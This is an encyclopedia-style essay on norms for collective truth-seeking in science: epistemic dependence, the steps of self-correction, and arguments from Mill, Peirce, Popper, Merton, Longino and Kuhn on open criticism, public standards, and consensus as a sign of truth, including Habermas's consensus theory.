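# Norms for collective truth-seeking: open criticism, public standards and consensus in scientific communities

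## How a group can correct its own errors: the basic ideas

Collective truth-seeking is inquiry by a group whose members depend on one another for evidence, as scientists do. Philosophers study it as part of social epistemology, the branch of the theory of knowledge that deals with groups, testimony and expertise. Much of their work concerns norms, which are rules about who may criticize a claim, what counts as evidence, and how a community should respond when a critic is right. John Stuart Mill, Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper all made criticism between people central to knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002). Philosophers in this field often ask what makes a group likely to notice its mistakes and stop relying on them, and when agreement within a group is a sign that it is right.

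### Relying on what others report

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) illustrates the basic difficulty with a 1983 physics paper that had 99 authors. To study short-lived "charmed" particles, the team fired a beam of high-energy light into a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid in which charged particles leave visible tracks. William Bugg, one of the physicists, told Hardwig that building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five regional groups, examined more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the authors did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

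Hardwig reduced the situation to a chain of five people, with letters standing for claims:

- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows that m, and that if m, then o.
- D knows that B knows that n, that C knows that o, and that if n and o, then p.
- E knows that D knows that p.

Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for p. Hardwig argued that if such research still produces knowledge, then either D and E know p "vicariously", without possessing the evidence for it, or the community of five knows p even though no single member does. He left the choice between these surprising conclusions to the reader, but thought the second might be easier to accept because it keeps the old idea that a knower must have the evidence.

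On either option, E's belief is only as good as work that E cannot inspect. Hardwig wrote that a layperson has to worry about an expert's motives, but he worried little about bias or bad faith between scientists, because colleagues can test each other's arguments and biased peers "will be found out". His own example gives some reason to doubt this, since the 99 authors were often laypeople with respect to each other's work. He also observed that scientists repeat an experiment only if it is important and something about it seems wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that scientists must often take criticisms on trust too, including reports that someone tried to repeat a result and failed.

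*Science Without Trust* (Machery 2025) replies that scientists need not trust their collaborators, though it accepts that most do. Machery distinguishes trusting a colleague, which means assuming that he has good reasons for what he reports, from relying on him, which means assuming only that he is able to have good reasons and is trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitters in this sense, without assuming that they will get a hit. Even Ty Cobb, one of the best hitters in history, got a hit in fewer than four of every ten at-bats. But on Machery's account, a scientist needs genuine indicators of a colleague's competence and intentions before she can reasonably rely on him. If she cannot judge his work herself, the obvious source is a record of claims that survived checking by people who could. Reasonable reliance therefore still depends heavily on how well the community catches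 errors.

### The steps of self-correction

Self-correction is the process by which a community finds an error, makes it known and stops relying on it. John Ioannidis argued in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012) that this does not always happen by default in science, although people often describe science as self-correcting. *Efficient Scientific Self-Correction in Times of Crisis* points out that somebody has to do the correcting. That work has at least five steps: someone checks the claim, finds the error, can say so safely, gets a hearing, and persuades others to change their beliefs.

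Suppose a laboratory reports that a drug lowers blood pressure, but the result comes entirely from a mistake in its data-processing code. The table gives the probability that each step succeeds, given that the earlier steps have succeeded, in two imaginary communities. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Step | Critics are safe | Critics fear for their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A competent person checks the result | 0.9 | 0.9 |
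| The checker finds the error | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The checker can safely say so | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Other researchers hear the criticism | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| They change their beliefs and stop relying on the result | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All five steps succeed | 0.59 | 0.07 |

The bottom row is the product of the five numbers above it. Even the community that does well at everything misses about four errors in ten, because 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. In the community where critics are afraid, the chance of correction is about 7%. Perfecting the other four steps would raise it only to 10%, since a product of probabilities cannot exceed the smallest of them. Doubling the chance that a critic can speak safely, from 0.1 to 0.2, would help more, because it would double the chance of correction. A field with excellent statistics and shared data could therefore still correct few of its errors if its critics are afraid to speak.

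Real communities usually get more than one attempt. If ten people in the fearful community each went through the sequence independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (1 − 0.066)¹⁰, or about 49%. This holds only if their reasons for silence are unrelated. Suppose all ten depend on the same funder, who tolerates criticism with probability 0.1 and otherwise punishes it. Then nine times out of ten they all stay silent, and the chance of correction is below 10% however many critics there are.

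Some evidence suggests that, in practice, the sequence breaks when people notice a problem but don't report it. For *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021), psychology researchers wrote 13 statements about why they had lost confidence in one of their own published findings. An accompanying survey across disciplines suggested that such doubts are common but rarely become public, even though the researchers who have them are the people best placed to see a problem. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) argues that journals provide little between full retraction and a brief erratum that later readers may miss, so an error can severely damage a career, and people hide errors. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the survey.

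The chance of correction also affects how many false claims appear in the first place. The philosopher David Hull argued that scientists have a strong incentive not to cheat because they would lose their reputations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this incentive depends on cheaters having a good chance of being caught.

A community can also err by giving up a true claim because of a bad criticism. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) warns that retracting work that later turns out to be right can harm reputations and erode trust in the process. It also warns that later studies build on flawed work when it stays uncorrected. We should therefore judge a community by whether its beliefs change when criticism is sound, not by how often they change.

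### Norms that protect the steps

The sociologist Robert Merton and the philosopher Helen Longino drew up the best-known lists of norms for scientific communities. Five norms cover the steps above:

- Open criticism: anyone competent may publicly challenge any claim, method or assumption, and there are places to do so. This makes checking more likely, and it gives critics a way to get a hearing.
- Public standards: the community states its criteria of evidence openly, so that critics and defenders can both appeal to them. A checker needs such criteria to establish that something is an error, and everyone else needs them to tell a sound criticism from a bad one.
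- Uptake: the community answers criticism and changes its beliefs when the criticism is sound. This covers the hearing and the change of belief.
- Freedom from coercion: nobody uses threats, punishment or dependence to make people assert or withhold a view for reasons other than evidence. This protects the critic who has found an error and must decide whether to speak. Explicit threats are not necessary for coercion, since a student who needs a reference from her supervisor may keep quiet without any warning.
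- Independence: the errors of different inquirers do not come from a common source. This is a matter of degree. It protects the finding of errors, because a second laboratory that runs the same faulty code will get the same wrong answer.

The word "competent" in the first norm matters. Hardwig held that a layperson can raise a good objection to an expert's view, but that only people with the relevant expertise can judge how good it is. If he is right, open criticism does not require a community to give every objection equal time, though it does require some fair way to decide who is competent. Vazire, in *Towards a more self-correcting science*, puts transparency first among the things a community serious about self-correction would need, because it makes errors easier to detect and correct.

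Science has three main institutions for correcting its errors. One is peer review, in which outside experts critically assess a manuscript, usually before a journal publishes it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, calls peer review an important extension of the scientific process but concedes that its value is "widely debated".

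Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether its result holds. The US National Academies' report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "reproducibility" for getting the same results again from the original data and code. In the blood-pressure example, rerunning the laboratory's code would reproduce the mistake.

A retraction is a journal's public notice that a paper is unreliable or that its authors broke the rules of research or publishing. The Committee on Publication Ethics' 2025 guidance, summarized in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, calls for only a correction when a small error leaves the conclusions intact, and for an "expression of concern" when doubts are credible but unresolved. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), which considers research by AI agents, proposes going further,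 with a record that shows a claim's current standing separately from the fact that it was once published.

### Three claims about consensus

Consensus is agreement on a claim by all or nearly all qualified members of a community. Some philosophers set a stricter standard. Aviezer Tucker, for example, requires that no expert dissent. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, rejects this standard because complete agreement hardly ever occurs. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, yet there is plainly a consensus that it does. People who appeal to consensus may be making any of three different claims.

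The most ambitious claim about consensus is that it is what truth means. Peirce came close to this when he described truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two readings of the passage. On one, truth depends on the agreement of inquirers. On the other, reality is independent of what anyone thinks and eventually causes inquirers to agree. Neither reading makes present agreement the test of truth, because Peirce was writing about the eventual result of inquiry. The usual objection to any stronger view is that the number of people who accept a claim does not make it true. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* gives the example of the "Pi Bill" of 1897. Indiana's House of Representatives voted for the bill, which would have redefined pi, but the vote could not change pi's actual value.

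A more modest view is that consensus is distinct from truth but can be evidence of it. Agreement is evidence only if it probably would not have come about had the agreed claim been false, so whether a consensus is evidence depends on how it arose. Miller calls a consensus knowledge-based when the group members' shared knowledge explains it, and he contrasts this with agreement that comes from a common bias, a common enemy or luck.

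Consensus can also serve as a practical basis for action. Members of a committee that has to issue advice can agree to let a claim stand as the group's view without each of them believing it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert calls this joint acceptance. It also occurs in research. In the 18th century, some scientists believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and others treated the fluid as a useful device, but both groups used it in their reasoning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, has a related rule. Beatty explains in *Consensus* that the panel uses "consensus" to mean that no one openly objects. He sees a drawback in such procedures, which is that they don't show how far the individual members agree.

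A practical consensus causes problems when people treat it as evidence. In 1956 leading American geneticists issued a joint report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. According to research by Beatty that Miller describes, the report hid major disagreements about safe levels of exposure. The geneticists feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. A reader who counted the signatures as separate judgments in favor of the same safe level would have been badly misled.

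The opposite mistake is to demand unanimity before anyone acts. In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), John Beatty and Alfred Moore argue that this demand harms deliberation and transparency. In their view, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, which improves when there is a minority that the others cannot dismiss. A group can then adopt a position openly while some members still disagree.

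### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophers can show by argument what a norm is for and which assumptions it depends on, and they can refute the claim that a norm guarantees knowledge with a single counterexample. But they need empirical evidence to learn how often real communities follow the norm and how much difference it makes when they do.

Mathematical models make assumptions exact. A modeler can show by proof or simulation that a certain pattern of communication leads a group to the wrong answer, so the mechanism is possible. Whether it operates in an actual field depends on whether the assumptions hold there, and Miller notes that these assumptions need their own defense.

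In the laboratory, researchers can give groups a problem with a known answer and count how many solve it when one condition changes, such as whether members talk before they vote. The same design works for debate, in which two parties argue before a judge who knows less than they do. These experiments give the clearest evidence of cause and effect, but the participants are often strangers who meet for an hour and have no careers at stake.

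Trials inside science come closer to the real setting. For example, a journal can randomly assign manuscripts to different kinds of review. But nobody knows for certain which manuscripts are correct, so researchers have to plant errors or use a substitute for correctness, such as ratings of quality.

The published record covers far more research than any trial. Replications, corrections and retractions show how often and how quickly a field has dealt with known errors, but reveal little about undetected ones. A rise in retractions may mean either more bad work or better detection.

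Historical cases are the only evidence that spans decades, and historians often know the right answer when the people involved did not. They can trace an error through the steps and find where correction failed. But people remember the dramatic cases, and nobody can rerun a case with a different norm.

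## Philosophical arguments for open criticism and public standards

Philosophers defended open criticism long before anyone tried to measure its effects, but they disagreed about its purpose. Mill thought it justifies our confidence in our beliefs, while Popper and Longino valued it mainly as protection against biases that people cannot see in themselves.

### Mill on silencing an opinion

John Stuart Mill made the best-known case in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He had religion and politics in mind as well as science, and he opposed social pressure as much as censorship. The threat of losing one's living, he thought, can silence people as effectively as prison. His first argument concerns opinions that may be true:

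1. Nobody is infallible, so an opinion that seems certainly false may be true.
2. We can reasonably rely on a fallible belief if people have had every chance to refute it and have failed.
3. People who silence an opinion take away that chance.
4. Therefore they also take away the reason for relying on the belief that they wanted to protect.

Mill considered the objection that governments should be able to suppress opinions they judge to be false and harmful, since they already levy taxes and fight wars on judgments that may be mistaken. He replied that a government can act on a belief and still leave others free to show that it is wrong, but suppressing the opposing view takes away that freedom. Claiming only that an opinion is harmful does not avoid the problem, because people can be wrong about that too.

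A made-up example shows how much the chance of refutation matters. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and critics never refute true claims. If critics are free to speak and refute 80% of false claims, a claim that survives has a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%, of being true. If fear keeps most critics quiet, so that they refute only 10% of false claims, that probability is only about 53%. The example also suggests that Mill overstated his case when he made "complete liberty" to contradict an opinion a condition of any rational assurance, because assurance comes in degrees and a community with fairly good critics can have a fair amount of it.

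Mill thought it more common for two conflicting opinions to share the truth between them than for one to be true and the other false. He wrote that educated people in the 18th century admired modern civilization almost without reservation, while Rousseau attacked it. Mill judged that Rousseau was further from the truth than they were but had seen things they missed, such as the value of a simple life. This second argument depends on how often a rejected opinion contains something of value. That may be common in politics, where people weigh many considerations against each other, but it is less plausible for a narrow factual question, on which a dissenter may simply be wrong.

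Mill argued that even a wholly false opinion is useful, because people who never hear objections to a true belief forget the reasons for it and eventually forget what it means. An astronomer who cannot say why the sun does not go around the earth, for example, doesn't understand the grounds for her own view. Mill wanted people to hear objections from those who sincerely hold them, since teachers tend to present their opponents' arguments weakly. Still, this argument supports practice in answering objections more than it supports keeping real opponents. Mill welcomed the growing number of settled questions and hoped that teachers would find a substitute for dissent, such as Socrates' questioning.

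He made an exception for mathematics, where he thought there was nothing to say on the wrong side of a question. But mathematicians make mistakes too. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Percy Heawood found the flaw 11 years later.

Mill did not believe that true opinions prevail automatically. By his count, the authorities had crushed the Reformation at least twenty times before Luther. He wrote that the only real advantage of a true opinion is that people keep rediscovering it until it appears at a favorable time. He also conceded that free discussion often hardens the views of committed partisans, and that it mainly helps the "calmer and more disinterested bystander". His case therefore depends on an audience that has not taken sides, which a small field may lack if all its experts belong to opposing camps.

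### Peirce on four ways to settle a question

Mill had more to say about keeping discussion open than about what should settle it, which is the subject of Peirce's *The Fixation of Belief* (1877). Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher and scientist, described doubt as an uncomfortable state from which people struggle to escape. He called this struggle inquiry, and compared four ways of ending it:

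- Tenacity: a person clings to a belief and avoids anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper, in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce thought that this method fails because people live among others who disagree, and sooner or later it occurs to them that those opinions may be as good as their own.
- Authority: a state or church teaches one doctrine, hides the alternatives and punishes dissenters. But no institution can control opinion on every subject. Some people notice that other countries and other ages have believed differently, and realize that they owe their own beliefs to the accident of where they grew up.
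- What is agreeable to reason: people talk freely and adopt whatever seems reasonable to them. Plato found it reasonable that the distances between the celestial spheres should match the lengths of strings that produce harmonious notes. The young Kepler preferred to derive them from the regular solids. Nothing in the method decides between the two, so opinion changes as fashion does.
- Science: people let their beliefs depend on things that are unaffected by what anyone thinks. Because these things act on everyone's senses, investigators who start far apart can reach the same conclusion.

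Peirce objected to adopting beliefs because they seem agreeable to reason. People who do this may have all the freedom of speech that Mill wanted, so Peirce's objection supports public standards as well as open criticism. Without evidence that is independent of the speakers, free discussion may go on forever or end in agreement that reflects only shared taste.

Peirce also pointed out that science is the only one of the four methods that people can apply wrongly by its own test. If the test of a doctrine is what the state thinks, the state cannot be mistaken about it. But a scientist can follow a rule of investigation and learn from further investigation that the rule was bad.

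Peirce's claim that the rival methods break down is the weak point in his argument. He held that inquirers seek only a firm belief, so a method fails if it leaves them in doubt. Yet he admitted that creeds change too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime and that authority would always govern most people, so by his own measure authority succeeds. Near the end of the essay he gave a better reason for preferring science, which is that people want their opinions to agree with the facts and the other methods give them no reason to expect this. But this reason is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that a firm belief satisfies us completely, whether it is true or false.

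The scientific method also presupposes that there are facts independent of opinion. Peirce accepted that science could not prove this without arguing in a circle. He replied that practicing science gives nobody a reason to doubt the assumption, and that anyone troubled by two conflicting claims already assumes there is a fact for the claims to be right about.

### Popper and Merton on objectivity without impartial scientists

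Scientists have prejudices like everyone else, so it is not obvious how their beliefs come to depend on facts. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper answered that objectivity belongs to the public method that scientists use together. *Popper's Institutional Turn* (2017) explains that he saw any impartiality in individual scientists as a result of how science is organized, not as the source of its objectivity. Popper argued that Robinson Crusoe could not do science alone on his island because nobody else was there to check his results.

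Popper described two features of the public method in passages that appear in *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016). Scientists freely criticize one another's theories, including those of authorities, in a "friendly-hostile co-operation". They also settle disputes by public experience, which anyone who takes the trouble can repeat. A scientist's complete conviction that his own theory is right does little harm if his rivals treat it as a challenge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill expected criticism to improve opinions, whereas Popper thought its function was to eliminate false theories.

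His account assumes that trained people can repeat an experiment and judge for themselves. That was hardly true of the huge particle experiment that Hardwig described. The account also assumes that scientists have different prejudices. Rivals who share a prejudice have no reason to challenge it, and repeating an experiment will not expose it if everyone interprets the result the same way.

Robert Merton asked which rules keep this kind of mutual checking going. Enebakk, in *The Three Merton Theses*, traces Merton's idea of an "ethos of science" to 1938. The famous statement of it came during the Second World War, after the Nazis had excluded Jews from German science and while some physicists were contrasting a practical "Aryan" science with a dogmatic kind that they attributed to others. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, listed four norms:

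- Universalism: scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the race, nationality, religion or class of the person who makes it. A Nuremberg decree, Merton remarked, cannot invalidate the Haber process, the industrial method of making ammonia. The norm also opens scientific careers to anyone with the ability.
- Communism, in the sense of common ownership: findings belong to the community, and the discoverer's only property is recognition. Secrecy violates this norm, and it hinders criticism because nobody can check data that they have never seen.
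- Disinterestedness: scientists answer to expert colleagues, so they have little to gain from false claims. Merton did not suppose that they were unusually honest people.
- Organized skepticism: scientists suspend judgment and examine beliefs by empirical and logical criteria, even when a church or state treats those beliefs as sacred.

Merton inferred the norms from what scientists wrote about their work and from their indignation when colleagues broke the rules. Sociologists who later went into laboratories found researchers who were secretive and protective of their ideas. According to Aviles and Vertesi (2026), scholars came to see the norms as misplaced idealism. Merton had a partial answer, which was that scientists can affirm a norm even while breaking it. After 93 German scientists and scholars signed a manifesto in 1914, scientists on both sides of the war accused their enemies of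 dishonesty and incompetence. Merton observed that national bias is a disgrace only to people who accept universalism, so the accusers were affirming that norm while violating it. But a norm that scientists profess and often break may do little to correct their errors.

Aviles and Vertesi instead read Merton as criticizing science under totalitarian rule and prescribing how a democracy should protect science. On this reading, secrecy among scientists does not count against the norms, though it suggests that the norms need more support than good intentions.

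Merton's claim about honesty is easier to challenge. He wrote that fraud was virtually absent from science and suggested that this was because scientists police one another, but he could only have known about frauds that someone had caught. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism took 12 years to debunk.

### Longino on background assumptions

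Helen Longino built her account of science around the problem of shared prejudice. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), restated an argument from her 1990 book *Science as Social Knowledge*. In outline:

1. Data do not by themselves determine which hypothesis they support. Scientists need background assumptions to connect the two.
2. These assumptions may reflect personal preferences or social values.
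3. An assumption that everyone in a community shares is easy to overlook.
4. Therefore, to limit the influence of such preferences on its conclusions, a community needs criticism from people who do not share its assumptions.

Suppose people who drink a little wine have fewer heart attacks than people who drink none. Researchers who assume the two groups are otherwise alike will see this as evidence that wine protects the heart. Others may suspect that many non-drinkers gave up alcohol because they were already ill, and will see the same data as evidence that illness makes people stop drinking. More data of the same kind won't show who is right. Someone has to state the assumption and test it, for example by separating lifelong abstainers from people who quit.

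Longino gave the example of particle physics, where physicists need a theory of the detector before they can treat its signals as evidence about particles. She still held that observation and experiment provide the grounds for a theory that are hardest to overturn, and she did not conclude that any interpretation is as good as another.

Longino set four conditions that a community must meet if its agreement is to qualify as knowledge:

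1. Venues: there are publicly recognized places to criticize evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
2. Uptake: the community does more than tolerate dissent. Its beliefs change over time in response to criticism.
3. Public standards: members must attend to criticism that bears on the community's aims, and may ignore criticism that does not. Anyone can apply the standards, including people who do not share all of them.
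4. Tempered equality of intellectual authority: agreement comes from a critical discussion that includes every relevant perspective. It does not come from political or economic power, or from shutting out dissenters. The equality is "tempered" because people with different training and records need not have equal authority on every matter.

Longino's tempered equality goes further than Merton's universalism. A community satisfies universalism if it turns no able person away for irrelevant reasons, even if all its members think alike. Tempered equality also gives the community a duty to include people who think differently.

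### Commitment and "healthy dogmatism"

Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists make much of their progress by not questioning fundamentals. In ordinary periods they share a paradigm, which is a model of successful research and the theories, methods and standards that go with it. Because they take it for granted, they can study narrow problems in great detail, and they don't give up a good theory at the first difficulty. Kuhn thought that commitment to a paradigm even helps them find errors, since only people with precise expectations notice when something has gone wrong.

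Astronomers' experience with Newton's theory of gravity shows that keeping a theory despite conflicting observations can help or hinder research. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept the theory and looked for an unknown planet, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from predictions, they searched for another planet, which does not exist. Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

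Astronomers would have been wrong to drop Newton's theory as soon as a critic pointed to Uranus's orbit. The social epistemologist Alvin Goldman has similarly suggested that science needs a "healthy dogmatism". This conflicts less than it seems to with Longino's demand for uptake, because that demand applies to a community over time. One astronomer can stick with Newton's theory while another works on an alternative. The community can also answer a criticism by explaining why it is keeping a theory for now.

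This reply works only if stubborn people defend different theories. If every astronomer, journal and funder backs the same theory, nobody is left to develop a rival. The reply also sets no point at which the community should lose confidence in a theory. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than 50 years when Einstein explained it, and it is hard to say when they should have lost confidence in Newton's theory of gravity.

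### Is objectivity only agreement?

Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, accepts much of Longino's account but denies that it connects diversity with truth. Freedman argues that if a claim is objective once it has survived criticism from a diverse community, then objectivity is only agreement by that community's standards, and communities have often agreed on false theories. Longino answers that the world resists bad standards; for example, people will not relieve their hunger by reading tea leaves. Freedman objects that Longino assumes this without arguing for it.

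Longino and Freedman also disagree about why exclusion is bad for science. Longino called the exclusion of women and some racial minorities a "cognitive failing" as well as an injustice. Freedman thinks the real value of diversity is political, because a more diverse community will take account of a wider range of human needs.

Diverse criticism may make truth more likely, though Freedman is right that it does not guarantee it. Similarly, a second doctor's opinion is worth having even though both doctors may be wrong. Freedman accepts that a larger and more diverse group is more likely to spot an unwarranted assumption. Longino must assume that the world constrains what people observe, since otherwise removing bad assumptions would bring nobody closer to the truth. But Peirce needed the same assumption, and so does anyone who hopes to learn from an experiment.

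It is harder to say which differences between people matter. Freedman asks why a community should want diversity of race and gender but not of height and weight, and answers that it should look at who benefits from science and who bears its burdens. Which differences help a community find errors depends on the assumption being checked. In the wine example, a doctor whose patients gave up drinking when they fell ill may immediately see a problem that ten researchers from ten countries might miss because they all learned the same method.

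### Who sets the standards?

Another objection is that Longino's conditions are circular. Eigi (2019), in *How to think about shared norms and pluralism without circularity*, reports Anna Leuschner's version, in which a community needs objective standards to decide which perspectives are relevant, but can't have those standards until it has included the relevant perspectives. In practice, established members might use their current standards to keep out the people who would criticize them.

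In Longino's account, critics can challenge one standard by appealing to others that they hold fixed for the time being. For example, Kuhn listed five values that guide the choice between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Consistency includes agreement with accepted theories in other fields. Longino found that some feminist writers on science prefer novelty to this kind of consistency, because they suspect that accepted theories contain a bias against women. People on both sides value accuracy, so they can ask whether theories that fit with accepted ones have matched the data better than theories that break with them.

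A community can thus begin with imperfect standards and improve them, which removes the circularity. The practical danger remains, because members may still be unwilling to listen. As a political remedy, Leuschner proposed that decision-makers set up diverse bodies case by case, possibly with quotas. Eigi replies that this may not be enough, because experts can invite outsiders and then ignore them. Drawing on the philosopher Isabelle Peschard, she suggests that people share norms when they are answerable to one another, even if their methods and beliefs differ.

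Eigi's example is the Arctic Climate Impact Assessment of 2005. Indigenous peoples contributed their knowledge of snow, ice and weather patterns, and helped to write and review parts of the report. The case shows that such cooperation is possible, but Eigi chose it because it went well, so it is weak evidence of how often other attempts succeed.

### Manufactured doubt

People who profit from delay can also exploit open criticism. The epidemiologist David Michaels has described how companies manufacture uncertainty about the dangers of their products. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in 1969. A company can pay qualified scientists to raise objections and call for more studies, and present the resulting argument as proof that the experts disagree. This might work on the public because, as Merton had observed earlier, laypeople often cannot tell genuine scientific authority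 from an imitation.

When deciding whether to exclude critics, a community does better to look at their behavior than their motives. A paid critic may be right, and Mill observed that people constantly misrepresent the other side in good faith. Someone who repeats an objection for years and never deals with the answers is not answerable to anyone in Eigi's sense. Other scientists can point to the earlier answers and move on. They don't all have to respond to every objection, as long as somebody has.

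Mill's argument allows scientists to refuse to spend time on a claim, because that is different from silencing it. In 1775, after decades of failed proposals, the French Academy of Sciences declared that it would no longer consider perpetual motion machines. Inventors could still build them, and a machine that plainly worked could have reopened the question. The difference shrinks when a few institutions control the jobs, money and journals in a field, since a critic whom they all ignore has almost no way to be heard.

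Attention to behavior will not catch every case, because a company with enough money can pay for a steady supply of new and competent objections, each of which seems to deserve an answer.

### What argument cannot settle

How a community should handle so many objections depends on quantities that philosophers cannot work out from first principles. As an invented example, suppose that critics in some field raise 1,000 objections a year, that ten are sound, and that each objection takes two days to examine. Examining them all would take 2,000 working days and uncover ten errors, or 200 days per error. Now suppose that editors reject 900 objections at a glance, including five of the sound ones. Examining the rest would take 200 days and uncover five errors, or 40 days per error, but the other five errors would remain.

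Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors do, what else the researchers could achieve in the time, and how well editors can recognize a sound objection at a glance. Mill's argument that a rejected opinion may be true does not help here, because it holds whether one in two such opinions is true or one in a million. Longino gave a reason to expect outsiders to notice what insiders miss, but did not estimate how often they do. Popper and Kuhn could have agreed that science needs both criticism and commitment and still disagreed about how much of each is best.

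## Philosophical arguments about consensus as a sign of truth

Most people cannot examine the objections to a scientific claim themselves, so they ask what experts agree on. Whether people should rely on that agreement depends on how it is related to truth, which philosophers have long disputed.

### Peirce's final opinion

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce described investigators who measure the speed of light in different ways. One studies the transits of Venus, another the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others use the methods of Fizeau and Foucault. Their results may differ at first but move toward a single value as each investigator improves his method. Peirce thought that all scientific research works like this. He therefore called truth the opinion fated to be agreed on, and said that the real is whatever this opinion describes.

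On one reading, the agreement makes the opinion true. Peirce saw the objection that this contradicts his definition of the real as independent of what anyone thinks. He replied that reality is independent of what any finite number of people think, but not necessarily of thought in general. He allowed that human perversity could lead everyone to accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the species lasted. This agreement would not make the claim true, because another species that later investigated the question for long enough would reach the true opinion.

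On the other reading, reality causes the agreement. Peirce wrote that investigation carries people to the same conclusion by "a force outside of themselves". His remark about another species fits this reading better, because two species that never meet have no reason to reach the same opinion unless something outside both leads them to it. But he also wrote that the object of the final opinion depends on what that opinion is, which favors the first reading.

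Lost facts are a problem for the view that truth is what investigators would finally agree on. Julius Caesar either sneezed on his tenth birthday or did not, but probably no investigation could now discover which, so on this view there may be no truth about whether he did. Peirce answered a similar objection by saying that we should not assume any clear question would stay unanswered if people investigated for long enough. He pointed out that a few years earlier, nobody would have expected to learn what stars are made of. His answer is more a hope than an argument, because starlight still reaches us and a sneeze may leave no trace.

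In the example of light, agreement is good evidence even before inquiry ends, because such different methods are unlikely to share the same error.

### Habermas's consensus theory

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas defended something close to the first reading in a 1973 essay, "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth"). Lafont (1995), in *Truth, Knowledge and Reality*, translates its central theses. His argument runs roughly as follows:

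1. A person who asserts something claims that it is true.
2. The question of truth comes up only when someone challenges the claim.
3. The result of an argument settles the challenge. Experience alone does not.
4. Therefore a statement is true if everyone else would agree to it in a rational discussion.

People also agree out of fear or ignorance, so Habermas had to specify which discussions count. In what he called an "ideal speech situation", all participants have an equal chance to open a discussion, ask questions, and make or challenge claims, and only the better argument sways them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* sets out a later version, which also requires that the discussion exclude nobody with something relevant to contribute and that speakers deceive neither others nor themselves. These conditions resemble Longino's norms, but she set hers for actual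 communities, while Habermas described an ideal that real discussions rarely meet and that participants can never prove they have met.

Lafont objects that the theory is "either trivial or false", depending on what it means to justify an assertion. If a justified assertion is one that expresses knowledge, the theory is trivial, because the traditional account of knowledge already requires truth, along with belief and good reasons. If a justified assertion is one with good reasons behind it, the theory is false, because people can have good reasons for false beliefs, as Ptolemy did for thinking that the sun goes around the earth.

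Habermas could answer that he meant reasons that would convince everyone under ideal conditions, which Ptolemy did not have. The American philosopher Donald Davidson replied to answers of this kind that people may still be wrong under any ideal conditions they can meet. For example, Ptolemy and his colleagues would still have had no telescope even if their discussion had been perfectly fair. Davidson also argued that conditions strict enough to rule out error have little to do with what humans can do.

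Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, found a different gap in Habermas's consensus theory. She observed in *Science and objectivity* that he had not taken part in the debates about truth and meaning that followed Kuhn's work. Kuhn argued that scientists may mean different things by the same word, as Newton and Einstein did by "mass". This matters for a theory based on agreement because, if Kuhn was right, two physicists can accept the same sentence without agreeing about the world. Hesse also criticized the usual alternative, the correspondence theory, on which a statement is true if it matches the facts. In *Habermas' Consensus Theory of Truth*, Hesse (1981) predicted that analytic philosophers' reliance on that theory would prove "seriously inadequate".

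Nicholas Rescher, an American philosopher, rejected the ideal of consensus. Habermas held that speech by its nature aims at agreement. Rescher (1995), in *Does Communication Require Consensus?*, replied that people can communicate without shared beliefs or values. A voter who explains her choice to an opponent, for example, may want only to be understood. Rescher also thought that reasonable people with different experiences will often reach different conclusions, and that they mostly need arrangements they can tolerate. He objected to consensus theories of truth because actual agreement does not guarantee truth and ideal agreement is never available to consult.

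Habermas soon saw the difficulties himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never let the 1973 essay appear in English. In *Truth and Justification* (1999), he held that the objective world, not ideal agreement, makes statements true. He still defined moral rightness by ideal agreement, because he did not think moral claims describe a world independent of our minds.

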